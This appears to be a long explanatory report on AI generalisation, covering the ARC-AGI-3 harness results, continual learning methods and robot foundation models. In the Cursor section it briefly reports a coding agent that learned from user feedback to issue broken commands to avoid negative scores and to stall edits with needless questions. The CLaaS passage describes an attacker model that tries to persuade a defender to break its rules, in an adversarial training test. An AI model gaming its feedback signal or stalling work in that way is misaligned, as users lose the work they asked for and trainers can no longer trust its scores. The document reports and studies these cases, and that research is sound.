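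| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With its memory intact, Astra scored almost the same at every reasoning-effort setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Memory may also explain why no effort beat low effort in the Standard harness. A model that can't reason privately has to reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

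Most of what Astra learned about a game was therefore in the record of its moves, their results, and its thoughts about them. This is in-context learning over hundreds of moves. Astra's ability to form and test ideas about an unfamiliar game came from training, but it lost the rules it discovered whenever the harness deleted them from the context. People would also do worse if they forgot their reasoning after every move.

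TNW's headline goes too far, though. The adapter contains no hints about the games, and similar settings didn't make an earlier model nearly as good. In July, OpenAI applied them to GPT-5.6 Sol and raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. That is a large gain, but the score is still far below Astra's 99.9%, even though the public games are easier. The widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% is also wrong, because Sol's figure comes from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Sol's 38.3% doesn't show that it beat Opus 5 either, because Opus 5 scored its 30.2% on the harder semi-private games.

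Some harnesses do supply part of the skill. A team at Duke University built one that let Claude Opus 4.6 run its own code over the history of a game. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation took this as evidence that hand-built strategies don't carry over to unseen games. In his reply to OpenAI, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet sensibly rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or with knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings open to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

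Models receive each frame as text, and the Duke result also bears on whether this keeps them from reading the games properly. The foundation says perception isn't the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 succeeded with the same frames once it had a suitable strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition: Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3* (2026) takes the opposite view. A score of 97.1% on one game shows that the model could read that game, but it doesn't rule out that reading grids of numbers sometimes holds models back.

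### Have the models practised?

A model may score well because it has trained on thousands of puzzles like those in the test. This can happen even if no test puzzle appears in the training data, so it differs from ordinary contamination. A developer can have a model invent and solve new puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of rounds, almost any new puzzle will be similar to one the model has practised. In Chollet's formula, the same score then represents less intelligence, because the model has more experience and the test has a lower generalisation difficulty.

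The foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. In its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's working referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the right colours for ARC puzzles, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The 90% scores on ARC-AGI-2 are therefore weaker evidence of general learning than they look.

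ARC-AGI-3's designers made the hidden games different in kind from the 25 public ones, and official scores exclude the public games. Developers can still build similar games for training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* names Opus 5 as the first record-holder open to this suspicion, because Anthropic developed it after the format became public. The article compares its result with its score on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about level with Anthropic's own Fable 5 and a rival model, Kimi K3, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way.

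Ning's finding is consistent with the model having practiced on similar games, but it doesn't show what Anthropic trained on, and a small private test may have quirks. The human testers also had a lifetime of experience with objects, screens and probably games. Even so, a system that states the rules before its first move seems much more likely to be recognizing a familiar kind of game than discovering how a new one works. Astra's results would be more convincing if it did equally well on hidden games in a format its developers had never seen.

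### What does a solution cost?

Another objection is that the models get their scores by using a lot of computing power. On ARC-AGI-2, a company called Poetiq got 54% in 2025 by having Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly, at $30 a task, whereas Opus 4.5 got 37.6% at $2.20 a task. ARC Prize plots scores against cost for this reason, and its *Leaderboard* page treats cost as part of efficiency.

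Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so Astra cost roughly 27 times as much. The gap would be far larger if the human cost included only the energy a brain uses.

This matters to anyone choosing between a person and a model for a job. It is less relevant to whether the model learned, because Chollet's formula counts information and leaves out computing power. A slow, expensive learner can still learn from very little experience. Brute force in the ordinary sense, trying moves until something works, would have given Astra a very low score. At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI systems could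 finish the games, but Astra overtook them.

### Right answers by the wrong rule

The intended rule in the invented puzzle about grey bars concerns the longest bar, but a solver might conclude that every bar of three or more cells turns red. That rule also fits all three examples and gives the right answer to the test. The two rules would give different answers on a grid with bars of five and three cells, but the test doesn't include one. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 mark only the final grid, so a solver can get the right answer using a rule that would fail on another grid.

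After o3 scored 87.5%, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether the score was evidence of intelligence in the model or of a weakness in the test. The program that won in 2020 had already solved a fifth of the puzzles by blind search.

Games are harder to solve by luck. A player who has misunderstood a mechanic will usually get stuck on a later level that combines it with others. Before accepting a game, the foundation checked that random play would almost never complete any level after the first. The 1.15 cap limits what a system can gain from a shortcut the designers overlooked.

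Astra's notes are further evidence. It recorded the games in its own shorthand, writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for planned changes to two coloured mechanisms. When another harness let it run code, it wrote a program for the maze game, added rules for combat and patrols as it met them, and compared its predictions with what happened on screen. A system that does this has a working model of the game, whatever we call the process that produced it. But the published notes are a selection, so we can't tell from them how often Astra won a level with a partly mistaken theory.

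ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that the model is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had already said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its reason is that the games are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed goal that someone designed. The foundation is looking at how its next tests could evaluate open-ended innovation, where nobody sets the goal in advance.

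## Can an AI system go on learning after its release?

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games as it played, but its parameters didn't change. Most released models are like this. A user who corrects a chatbot on Monday may have to correct it again on Tuesday. With continual learning, the model would keep the correction without losing anything else it had learned.

### Why developers freeze the parameters

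*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that retraining a large model from scratch is too expensive to do often. According to *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), smaller updates cost less, but each still needs training equipment and new evaluation and safety checks. Developers also usually use the same parameters for many customers, so anything a model learned from one customer, including a mistake or a private detail, could affect the others.

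An update can also damage what the model has already learned. Researchers showed in 1989 that training a network on a second task could overwrite what it had learned from the first. This problem, now known as catastrophic forgetting, can happen in a network with only two parameters.

Suppose such a network predicts the surcharge on a parcel by adding one parameter if the parcel is heavy and another if it is urgent. Both parameters start at zero. In the first task, every parcel is heavy and urgent, and the surcharge is £10. Each training step changes both parameters by the same amount, so both end at 5. In the second task, every parcel is heavy but not urgent, and the surcharge is £2. Training lowers the "heavy" parameter from 5 to 2 but doesn't change the "urgent" one, because these predictions don't use it.

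| | Heavy | Urgent | First task (correct: £10) | Second task (correct: £2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first task | 5 | 5 | £10 | £5 |
| After the second task | 2 | 5 | £7 | £2 |
| After training on both together | 2 | 8 | £10 | £2 |

The network could have handled both tasks, since the values 2 and 8 fit both perfectly. It forgot the first task because the second contained no urgent parcels, so nothing in the training corrected the growing error on them.

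Chen and colleagues describe three kinds of remedy. Rehearsal mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training. Here that would lead the network to 2 and 8, but someone has to store the old data and have the right to keep it. Regularisation penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. A strong penalty would hold the "heavy" parameter near 5, so the network would retain the first task but not fully learn the second. The third kind freezes the old parameters and adds new ones for each task, which prevents overwriting but makes it harder for one task to benefit from another.

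A network may also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that standard networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually became worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than a shallow network. Randomly resetting a small share of little-used units kept them able to learn. Those networks were far smaller than today's language models. Most of the newer experiments on language models have only three to six stages, so they can reveal forgetting but provide little evidence about plasticity over years of use.

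### Four ways to carry experience forward

Developers have four main ways to work around these obstacles. They can use longer inputs or written notes, which leave the parameters unchanged, or they can change the parameters through retraining or updates during use.

| Method | What is kept | What is lost | Who or what does the learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer inputs | Past conversations and files, word for word | Whatever no longer fits, and everything if the next session starts empty | The network, in context |
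| Notes and memory stores | Lessons in writing | Anything the notes omit or a search fails to find | The model or another program, which writes and retrieves the notes |
| Periodic retraining | Whatever developers put in the training data | Most of what individual users taught the old version | The developers, who choose the data and train a new version |
| Updates during use | Changes that improve the training score | Older skills, if an update overwrites them | A training program that runs alongside the product |

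### What a memory store can do

Tablan and colleagues tested a memory store on 97 simulated banking tasks. In each, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) talked to a customer played by another model and had to leave the bank's database in the correct state. Three versions of the agent could all search about 700 policy documents. The first had no memory. The second was told after each conversation only whether it had succeeded, and wrote itself a rule from that. The third was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure. A rule might specify which card to offer a frequent traveller who wants no annual fee.

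The agent went through all 97 tasks four times, attempting each task once per pass. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | No memory | Own experience | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

After solving a task, Mistral Large solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time with its own experience, but only 65% of the time with written instruction.

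The improvement also came from repeated tasks. On the first attempt, Mistral solved 6 tasks without memory, 5 with experience and 9 with instruction, differences small enough to be chance. By the fourth, it solved 14 with experience and 23 with instruction. Late in the first round, the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks, but they had no clear effect on tasks new to the agent. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. They may well be right, but if so, the experiment can't show whether experience with some tasks helps with others.

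The researchers have a good reply to the suspicion that the store simply held answers. The conversations varied between attempts, and each model did better with notes the other had written. Mistral reached 28.9% with Sonnet's notes, well above its score with its own. But all three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), released in October, is a harder test. It has 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments for the same professional role. In one task, the agent acts as an engineer maintaining an old processor design. It first works out which later bug fixes affect the design, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks security and writes up the faults for customers. Each assignment draws on earlier ones, and the agent must pass one to reach the next. The agent's parameters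 stay fixed, but it can keep notes throughout the exam.

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best of the 17 combinations of model and harness, passing 42.2% of the 600 assignments with one submission each. When given feedback and a second try after a failure, it passed 47.7% and finished 28 of the 120 tasks.

These scores don't measure learning alone, because a single failure ends the task and every assignment the agent didn't reach counts as failed. With feedback, Opus 5 passed 86% of the opening assignments and between 66% and 85% of those it reached at each later level. Those pass rates are enough to produce a low completion score even if the model learns well from experience. The exam's designers acknowledge that measuring the separate effect of knowledge kept from earlier tasks would require a comparison in which the agent's memory is wiped before each task. They haven't yet run that comparison.

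The exam does show how much a model's score depends on the software around it, called the harness. With feedback, the same six models averaged 28.2% in one harness and 16.8% in another. The harnesses may differ in more than how they handle memory, but nobody could predict either result from the model alone.

### Learning in the parameters

Some lessons may be hard to pass on as text. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) compared parameter updates with in-context learning on 100 scenarios in which one model had to obey complicated rules while another tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved, so a defence that worked early on might fail later.

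The defender was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It trained on the scenarios in five groups of 20, with only one attempt at each scenario. The system kept recent attempts and reused them for several updates to a small set of added parameters. After each group, the researchers tested the model on all five groups. In the table, "forgetting" is the average drop from a group's best score to its final one.

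| Method | Groups not yet met | Forgetting (points) | All groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2% |
| Earlier examples in the input | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ (reinforcement learning) | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation from written feedback | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

The final 75.2% covers scenarios the model had trained on, so 61.2% is better evidence that it had learned something general. That is more than twice the score with examples in the input. The model scored slightly lower with those examples than with no adaptation, though the difference is close to the variation between runs. Fallah and colleagues were testing their own system on one small model, and a larger model might make better use of examples.

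Written notes can also be used to change a model's parameters. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had small models play two grid games without telling them the rules. The models wrote down lessons from each game, and their success rate rose until the notes took up too much of the input. The researchers then trained each model to respond without the notes as it had with them. This moved the lessons into the parameters and freed the input for new ones. The trained model did better than the version that still relied on notes, and the cycle could start again. By the third round, one model's answers were about 70% of their original length.

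Google Research describes a related method in which a model alternates between use and "sleep". Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that the model moves recent information into fresh parameters while offline, then practises on examples it generates. When it learned a series of new languages, it lost almost none of its ability in the earlier ones. Google published the method as research in a post on 27 October 2026 and didn't announce a product that uses it.

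*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tests continual learning in a more everyday setting, using five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The factory machines produce too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual learning methods predicted maintenance needs better than the alternatives, including ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration, and cut cost-related measures by more than 40%. This is narrow AI, but it kept its old knowledge while learning from new products.

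### Different changes need different methods

Each of those experiments involved one kind of change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight methods using the same procedure, again with Qwen3-8B. Two rewrote the model's instructions, two used supervised fine-tuning, two used reinforcement learning, and two compressed information from the context into temporary or added parameters. After each stage, the researchers evaluated the model on the current, earlier and later stages.

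The first series covered using software tools, then financial questions, then biology, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the instructions, raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. Catastrophic forgetting can therefore happen without any change to the parameters, because new instructions can overwrite old ones. Only one method, SDFT, ended with all three scores at or above their starting values. It trains the model on the new task while pulling its answers towards those of its previous version.

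That tendency towards old answers became a problem when the facts changed. The researchers trained the model on facts that had changed between four versions of Wikipedia, dating from November 2025 to February 2026. They also tested it on facts that had stayed the same, scoring answers from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched the correct ones. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, was the best compromise, with an average gain of 1.6 points on changed facts and no matching loss on the others.

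GRPO did badly at predicting whether a company's shares would rise in the 30 days after its annual report. The researchers trained the model on one year's reports at a time, from 2015 to 2020. Share prices are a noisy signal, so GRPO can reinforce guesses that were right by chance. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose from near 50% to about 62%, but few future years were left to test by then, so the figure may partly reflect how the market moved.

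In the last experiment, agents carried out chains of steps in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A growing playbook of advice raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful runs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from zero to 40.0% on three-step chains, but only to 6.7% on ten-step chains.

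No method did well in every setting, and the researchers concluded that rewriting instructions is not enough in most of them. They tested a small model with its reasoning mode off, so their ranking of methods may not hold for the largest systems. The conflict between keeping old answers and replacing outdated ones will probably remain in those systems, because any model has to identify which of its answers a new fact affects.

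### Products that already update themselves

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests what a programmer might type next. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept or reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. For Composer, its coding agent, Cursor describes a similar process that produces a new version every five hours.

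The reported gains are small. In a comparison with live users, Composer's edits survived in their code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. A summary on daily.dev says training on users' reactions also taught the model to issue broken commands to avoid negative scores, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

Other companies can buy this kind of training. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, retrains open models on feedback from its customers' work, with people overseeing the process. Customers use the service to teach models about contract analysis and company valuation.

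These products do learn after release, but as part of a system of people, data and training software. Cursor's users all contribute to its next version, but they aren't each teaching a private assistant that will remember their project.

More dramatic claims need care. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November experiment in which a model edited its own parameters and raised its score on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session began with the original parameters, so the gains didn't carry over to the next. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made one that broke them. The newspaper found no independent replication.

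### Does the gap rule out general learning?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and co-author of the plasticity study, has argued that the lack of continual learning matters. So have Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. People become good at a job largely by doing it. Trajectory's developers make a similar point by comparing today's models to brilliant PhD students in their first job, in an economy where thirty years' experience is highly valued.

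Patel compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after a mistake and leaving written advice for the next. The next student won't be able to play, however good the advice is. The CLaaS results fit this argument, since earlier examples barely helped the model resist new attacks, while practice that changed its parameters helped a great deal.

The opposing view is that a fixed model with a good memory can learn continually, as Tablan and colleagues claim theirs can. Notes also have advantages over parameters, because people can read, correct or delete them, or give them to a different model. Retraining can then add what notes can't hold. Dong and colleagues accept part of both positions. They use notes to gather lessons but expect learning after release to become essential.

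Part of this dispute comes from treating learning and remembering as one ability. A person who could no longer form lasting memories might still learn the rules of a new game in an afternoon. We wouldn't say they had lost their general ability to learn, though they would struggle to hold down most jobs. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are evidence that a model with fixed parameters can learn a good deal within a session, but not that it could build up expertise over several years.

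How well memory and retraining can make up for this depends on the work. Programming suits them because Cursor's users accept or reject millions of suggestions, each within seconds. A manager may wait a year to find out whether a decision was right, and the reasons may be confidential or never written down. A developer then has little to train on, and someone would have to record what went wrong in the memory store.

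## Can robots handle tasks and places they were not trained on?

In 2026, robots folded laundry in homes they had never entered and copied short tasks after a single demonstration. Whether this is general learning depends on what was new in each test, because a robot that can work in any bedroom might still know only one chore. These robots run on robot foundation models, each of which is a single network, trained on data from many tasks and often many robots, that turns camera images and instructions into movements.

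### From camera images to movements

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a model that the company Physical Intelligence presented in April 2026. Most of its roughly 5 billion parameters belong to a vision-language model, already trained on images and text, which interprets the camera images and the instruction. A smaller part, the action expert, produces the movements.

When a robot using π0.7 is told to clean up the kitchen, one network picks the next step, such as opening the fridge door. That step doesn't specify how to grasp the handle, so a second network can generate an image of how the scene should look a moment later. π0.7 combines the step and the generated image with recent camera images and the robot's joint positions, and outputs a short series of movements. The robot carries out the first part, then π0.7 produces a new series from updated camera images and joint positions.

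Training works much as it does with text, except that π0.7 learns to predict the next movements in a recording. Training raises (approximately) the average over all recordings of

log π(a | o, C)

where a is the recorded series of movements, o is what the robot had just observed, C is the context, including the instruction, and π is the probability that the model gives to those movements.

Learning movements from demonstrations is difficult when there are several good ways to do a task. Suppose a mug stands between the robot's gripper and a sponge. Half the people who demonstrate the task go 10 cm to the left of the mug and half go 10 cm to the right. A network that minimises its squared error will predict the average, 0 cm, and the robot will knock the mug over. π0.7's action expert learns the range of possible movements and produces one of them, so the robot goes left or right.

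Mixing good and bad recordings causes a similar problem. Physical Intelligence therefore labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The model can then learn from clumsy or failed attempts without imitating them, because the user can ask for a fast, high-quality attempt.

GR00T 2, which Nvidia presented in November 2026, is a world-action model. It predicts the next moments of video together with the movements that would produce them. Nvidia's *What Is a World Action Model?* explains that such a system can derive its commands from a compressed prediction, without drawing full images. According to a Russian news article, *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), a smaller version controls a humanoid robot by planning the next 1.6 seconds of whole-body movement about once a second. A separate controller turns the plan into commands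 for the joints 50 times a second.

### Why robot data are scarce

Language models could be trained on text that people had already put on the web. There was no comparable record of robot movements, so developers have to make one. The most direct method is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while software records the images and commands. In Humanoid Guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes*, Nvidia's head of robotics points out that this can't produce more than 24 hours of data per robot per day, and in practice produces about three.

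Videos of people are much easier to collect than data from teleoperated robots. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, gathers them through a phone app and wearable cameras. More than 86,000 people take part each week and together add about 35 minutes of video every second, according to company figures reported by Леви in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*. That is about 50,000 hours a day. If each teleoperated robot recorded three hours a day, matching that amount would take nearly 17,000 robots.

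An hour of video contains less of what a robot needs, though. It shows where a person's hands went but not which motor commands would move a robot's arm in the same way, or how hard the person pressed. A compromise is for people to work with handheld grippers similar to the robot's own. Nvidia used all three sources for GR00T 2:

| Source | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Video filmed by people as they worked | 402,730 | 92% |
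| Handheld grippers | 10,184 | 2% |
| Teleoperated robots | 23,500 | 5% |

Training on human video seems to help. Nvidia varied the amount of it in GR00T 2's training and tested the results on 72 tasks for a two-handed robot. Success on the real robot rose from 50% with no human video to 70% with all of it. With an earlier model, Nvidia found that increasing human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled task completion.

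Developers can also generate data in simulation, where a robot can practise without breaking anything. Nvidia describes its data as a pyramid, with web data and human video at the base, synthetic data in the middle and a small amount of real robot data at the top. Simulated objects don't behave exactly like real ones, so a skill that works in simulation may fail in the real world.

### Six ways to be general

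Suppose a robot has learned, in one laboratory, to obey the instruction "put the mug in the dishwasher". We could test whether it generalises by changing any of six things:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | A wine glass instead of a mug |
| Room | A kitchen in someone's home |
| Wording | "Clear away what she was drinking from" |
| Body | A different robot with another kind of hand |
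| Task | Wiping the table |
| Length of the job | Clearing the table, loading the machine and starting it |

Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others. Nvidia (2025) acknowledged that GR00T N1.6, an earlier version of its model, still had difficulty with varied instructions and with tasks unlike those it was trained on.

The term "zero-shot" does not show these differences. In robotics, it often means that the robot had no demonstrations in the test home or with the test objects, though it may have practiced the chore extensively elsewhere.

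### Familiar chores in unfamiliar homes

The highest score comes from Sunday, a company developing a household robot called Memo. In Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), the robot folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in homes it hadn't seen before. The garments ranged from size XXS to 8XL and started out crumpled on a bed or in a basket. The company used the same model throughout and collected no data in the test homes. It excluded socks, underwear and bras because people usually pair, sort or hang them.

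ACT-2 therefore generalizes across homes and clothes, but only within a narrow range of tasks. Sunday shows the same model vacuuming and making coffee, but hasn't yet tested those chores to the same standard. The robot is also slow. It takes a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment, so a basket of 20 would take about 45 minutes.

Sunday also measured where the ability to cope with new homes comes from. It gave several models the same training in folding but different amounts of earlier training on recordings of people. It then ran 50 trials for each success rate:

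| Share of earlier training data used | Success in familiar conditions | Success in new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first model had only fitted its data, while the last had learned something that worked outside the company's own rooms. Inside them, the first would have looked nearly as good as the last.

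Figure ran a similar comparison with Helix 2.5, which it published on 17 September. The model is meant to let robots use learned skills with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar homes, which Fox (2026) calls the "holy grail" of robotics in the October article *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*. The robot went to 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds, all chores it had practised in other places.

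Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes a test in which the robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys, with a limit of one minute per toy, or fold each towel so that its corners met within an inch. There was no partial credit, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. An otherwise identical model that hadn't first trained on Figure's videos of people completed about 9%.

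Sunday's 99.1% and Figure's 56% don't show which robot is better, because the chores differ and the scores count different things. Sunday counted single garments, while Figure counted whole jobs. If a robot succeeds with each toy 96% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will put away all 14 toys only 0.96¹⁴ = 56% of the time. On the same assumption, a robot that folds 99.1% of garments will get through a basket of 20 without a failure about 83% of the time.

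The usual formula gives Sunday's margin of error, ±0.3 points, if all 785 attempts are independent. Attempts in the same home share a bed, a room and often a pile of clothes, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### New bodies and new tasks

Physical Intelligence makes broader claims for π0.7. After learning to fold T-shirts on some robots, the model folded them on another robot that had no laundry training. It did as well as expert human operators controlling that robot on their first attempts at the task. The comparison is well chosen because, like the model, the operators knew how to fold a shirt but had to work out how to do it with those arms.

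The company also reports that π0.7 follows open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it hasn't seen, and combines known skills into new tasks, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. In this case the robot generalised its movements, but a person supplied the plan by talking it through the task one step at a time. The company can then use this coaching to train the network that picks the steps, after which the robot does the task alone.

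Generalist AI has tested in-context learning in robots, using a recording of movements as the example. In August 2026, its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported an average success rate of 59% on 10 short tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet. Each demonstration lasted 3 to 12 seconds. With about 50 demonstrations per task and 10 training steps, the rate rose to 83%. The company calls this second method few-shot learning, but it is a very short form of fine-tuning.

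The model could also link two demonstrations. After seeing one recording of a person opening a pencil pouch and another of a person taking money out of it, the robot did both in a row, with connecting movements that neither recording contained. In another test, the company trained the model to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, then gave the robot a dustpan instead. The robot scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. The company searched nearly 1.9 million scenes from the earlier training and found nothing that closely resembled this.

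As with language models, it is hard to tell whether GEN-1.5 is learning a new task or recognising an old one. Its earlier training covered activities in homes, warehouses and factories, where people often open zips and jars. The 10 training steps changed its parameters by less than 0.15%, and Generalist AI describes such brief adaptation as closer to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". The company doesn't report the success rate on the same tasks without a demonstration, which would help to show how much each demonstration contributes. The dustpan episode is better evidence of flexibility, but it is a single example that the company selected.

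### How Nvidia chose its 50 tasks

Nvidia tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot hadn't practised. The average success rate was 40% with no demonstration, 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes in total, and the fine-tuning took about half an hour on a single graphics card. However, Infobae, citing TechRepublic, reports that Nvidia picked the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations.

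The 95% is therefore partly a product of the selection. No task on which five demonstrations had failed to produce a good result could enter the average. Suppose that Nvidia had tried 100 tasks and that half of them passed. The first row below contains its published averages, and I have made up the second:

| | Tasks | No demonstration | One | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 50 | 40% | 71% | 95% |
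| Failed | 50 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| All | 100 | 25% | 45.5% | 67.5% |

Including only the tasks that passed raises all three averages, even the one with no demonstrations, because a task that is easy to learn from five demonstrations is probably easier to do without any. It also exaggerates the benefit of demonstrations. In this example, five demonstrations add 55 points on the tasks that passed but only 42.5 points on all the tasks.

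The size of the effect depends on how many tasks failed. A failed task could have had any success rate from 0 to 80% after five demonstrations. If half the tasks failed, the average success rate over all tasks would be between 47.5% and 87.5%. If only one in ten failed, the average would be between 85.5% and 93.5%, and the selection would hardly matter.

Luck can raise the averages further if the company reports the same attempts it used to choose the tasks. Suppose a robot succeeds at a task 70% of the time and each test consists of ten attempts. It will succeed nine or ten times in about 15% of tests, so some tasks like this will pass the threshold and count as 90% or 100% in the average. Reporting new attempts at the chosen tasks instead would remove this error, but the average would still leave out the tasks that failed.

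Nvidia's result is still good evidence that the model can learn some tasks from very little data, but it doesn't show that a buyer can expect 95% on their own task after five demonstrations. The 40% figure is for a robot that had no demonstrations, but GR00T 2 is designed to transfer skills from people and other robots, so the model may have seen others do similar things. In that case, the test was of a new body as much as a new task.

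A fairer way to measure breadth is to let someone else pick the tasks. WALL-OSS-1.0, a model from the Chinese company X Square, scored 55.1% on 312 tasks that evaluators chose. This is far below 95% but may be closer to what a user would experience.

### Longer jobs

A long job requires the robot to keep track of what it has done, detect mistakes and choose the next step. Nvidia therefore pairs GR00T 2 with a reasoning model that divides the job into stages and monitors progress. Together they assembled a toy plane, a tractor and a car from scattered parts in 98, 97 and 97 of 100 attempts, respectively. Without the reasoning model, GR00T 2 succeeded in 71 to 84 of 100 attempts. The two models together also plugged five network cables into a switch in 19 of 20 attempts.

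The reasoning model makes the robot slower. In a test of sorting rubbish, the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions. Using this model also means that some of the robot's generality comes from a language model, which had already learned a good deal about tractors and planes. That matters to anyone who takes the result as evidence of what the robot model has learned, though not to someone who only wants a toy assembled.

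Robots may also have human help with new tasks. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a home robot whose owners can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar or complicated tasks. A video of NEO doing a new chore would therefore be evidence of general ability only if we knew that nobody was helping it.

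In a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant, an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts into position for welding. It did one job in one place, behind added safety barriers, so it didn't need general skills to be useful. A home robot has to handle far more, and a 56% completion rate isn't good enough for everyday chores. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics isn't solved.

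### Company tests and shared tests

The main results differ in what was new to the robot, what help it had and what counted as a success:

| Model | New to the robot | Training or help for the task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-2 | Homes and garments | Practice at folding elsewhere | 99.1% of garments |
| Helix 2.5 | Homes and objects | Practice at the three chores elsewhere | 56% of whole jobs |
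| π0.7 | T-shirt folding | Practice at folding on other robots | Level with expert operators' first attempts |
| GEN-1.5 | Short tasks | One demonstration | 59% on 10 tasks |
| GR00T 2 | Tasks, after selection | None, one or five demonstrations | 40%, 71% or 95% on 50 tasks |

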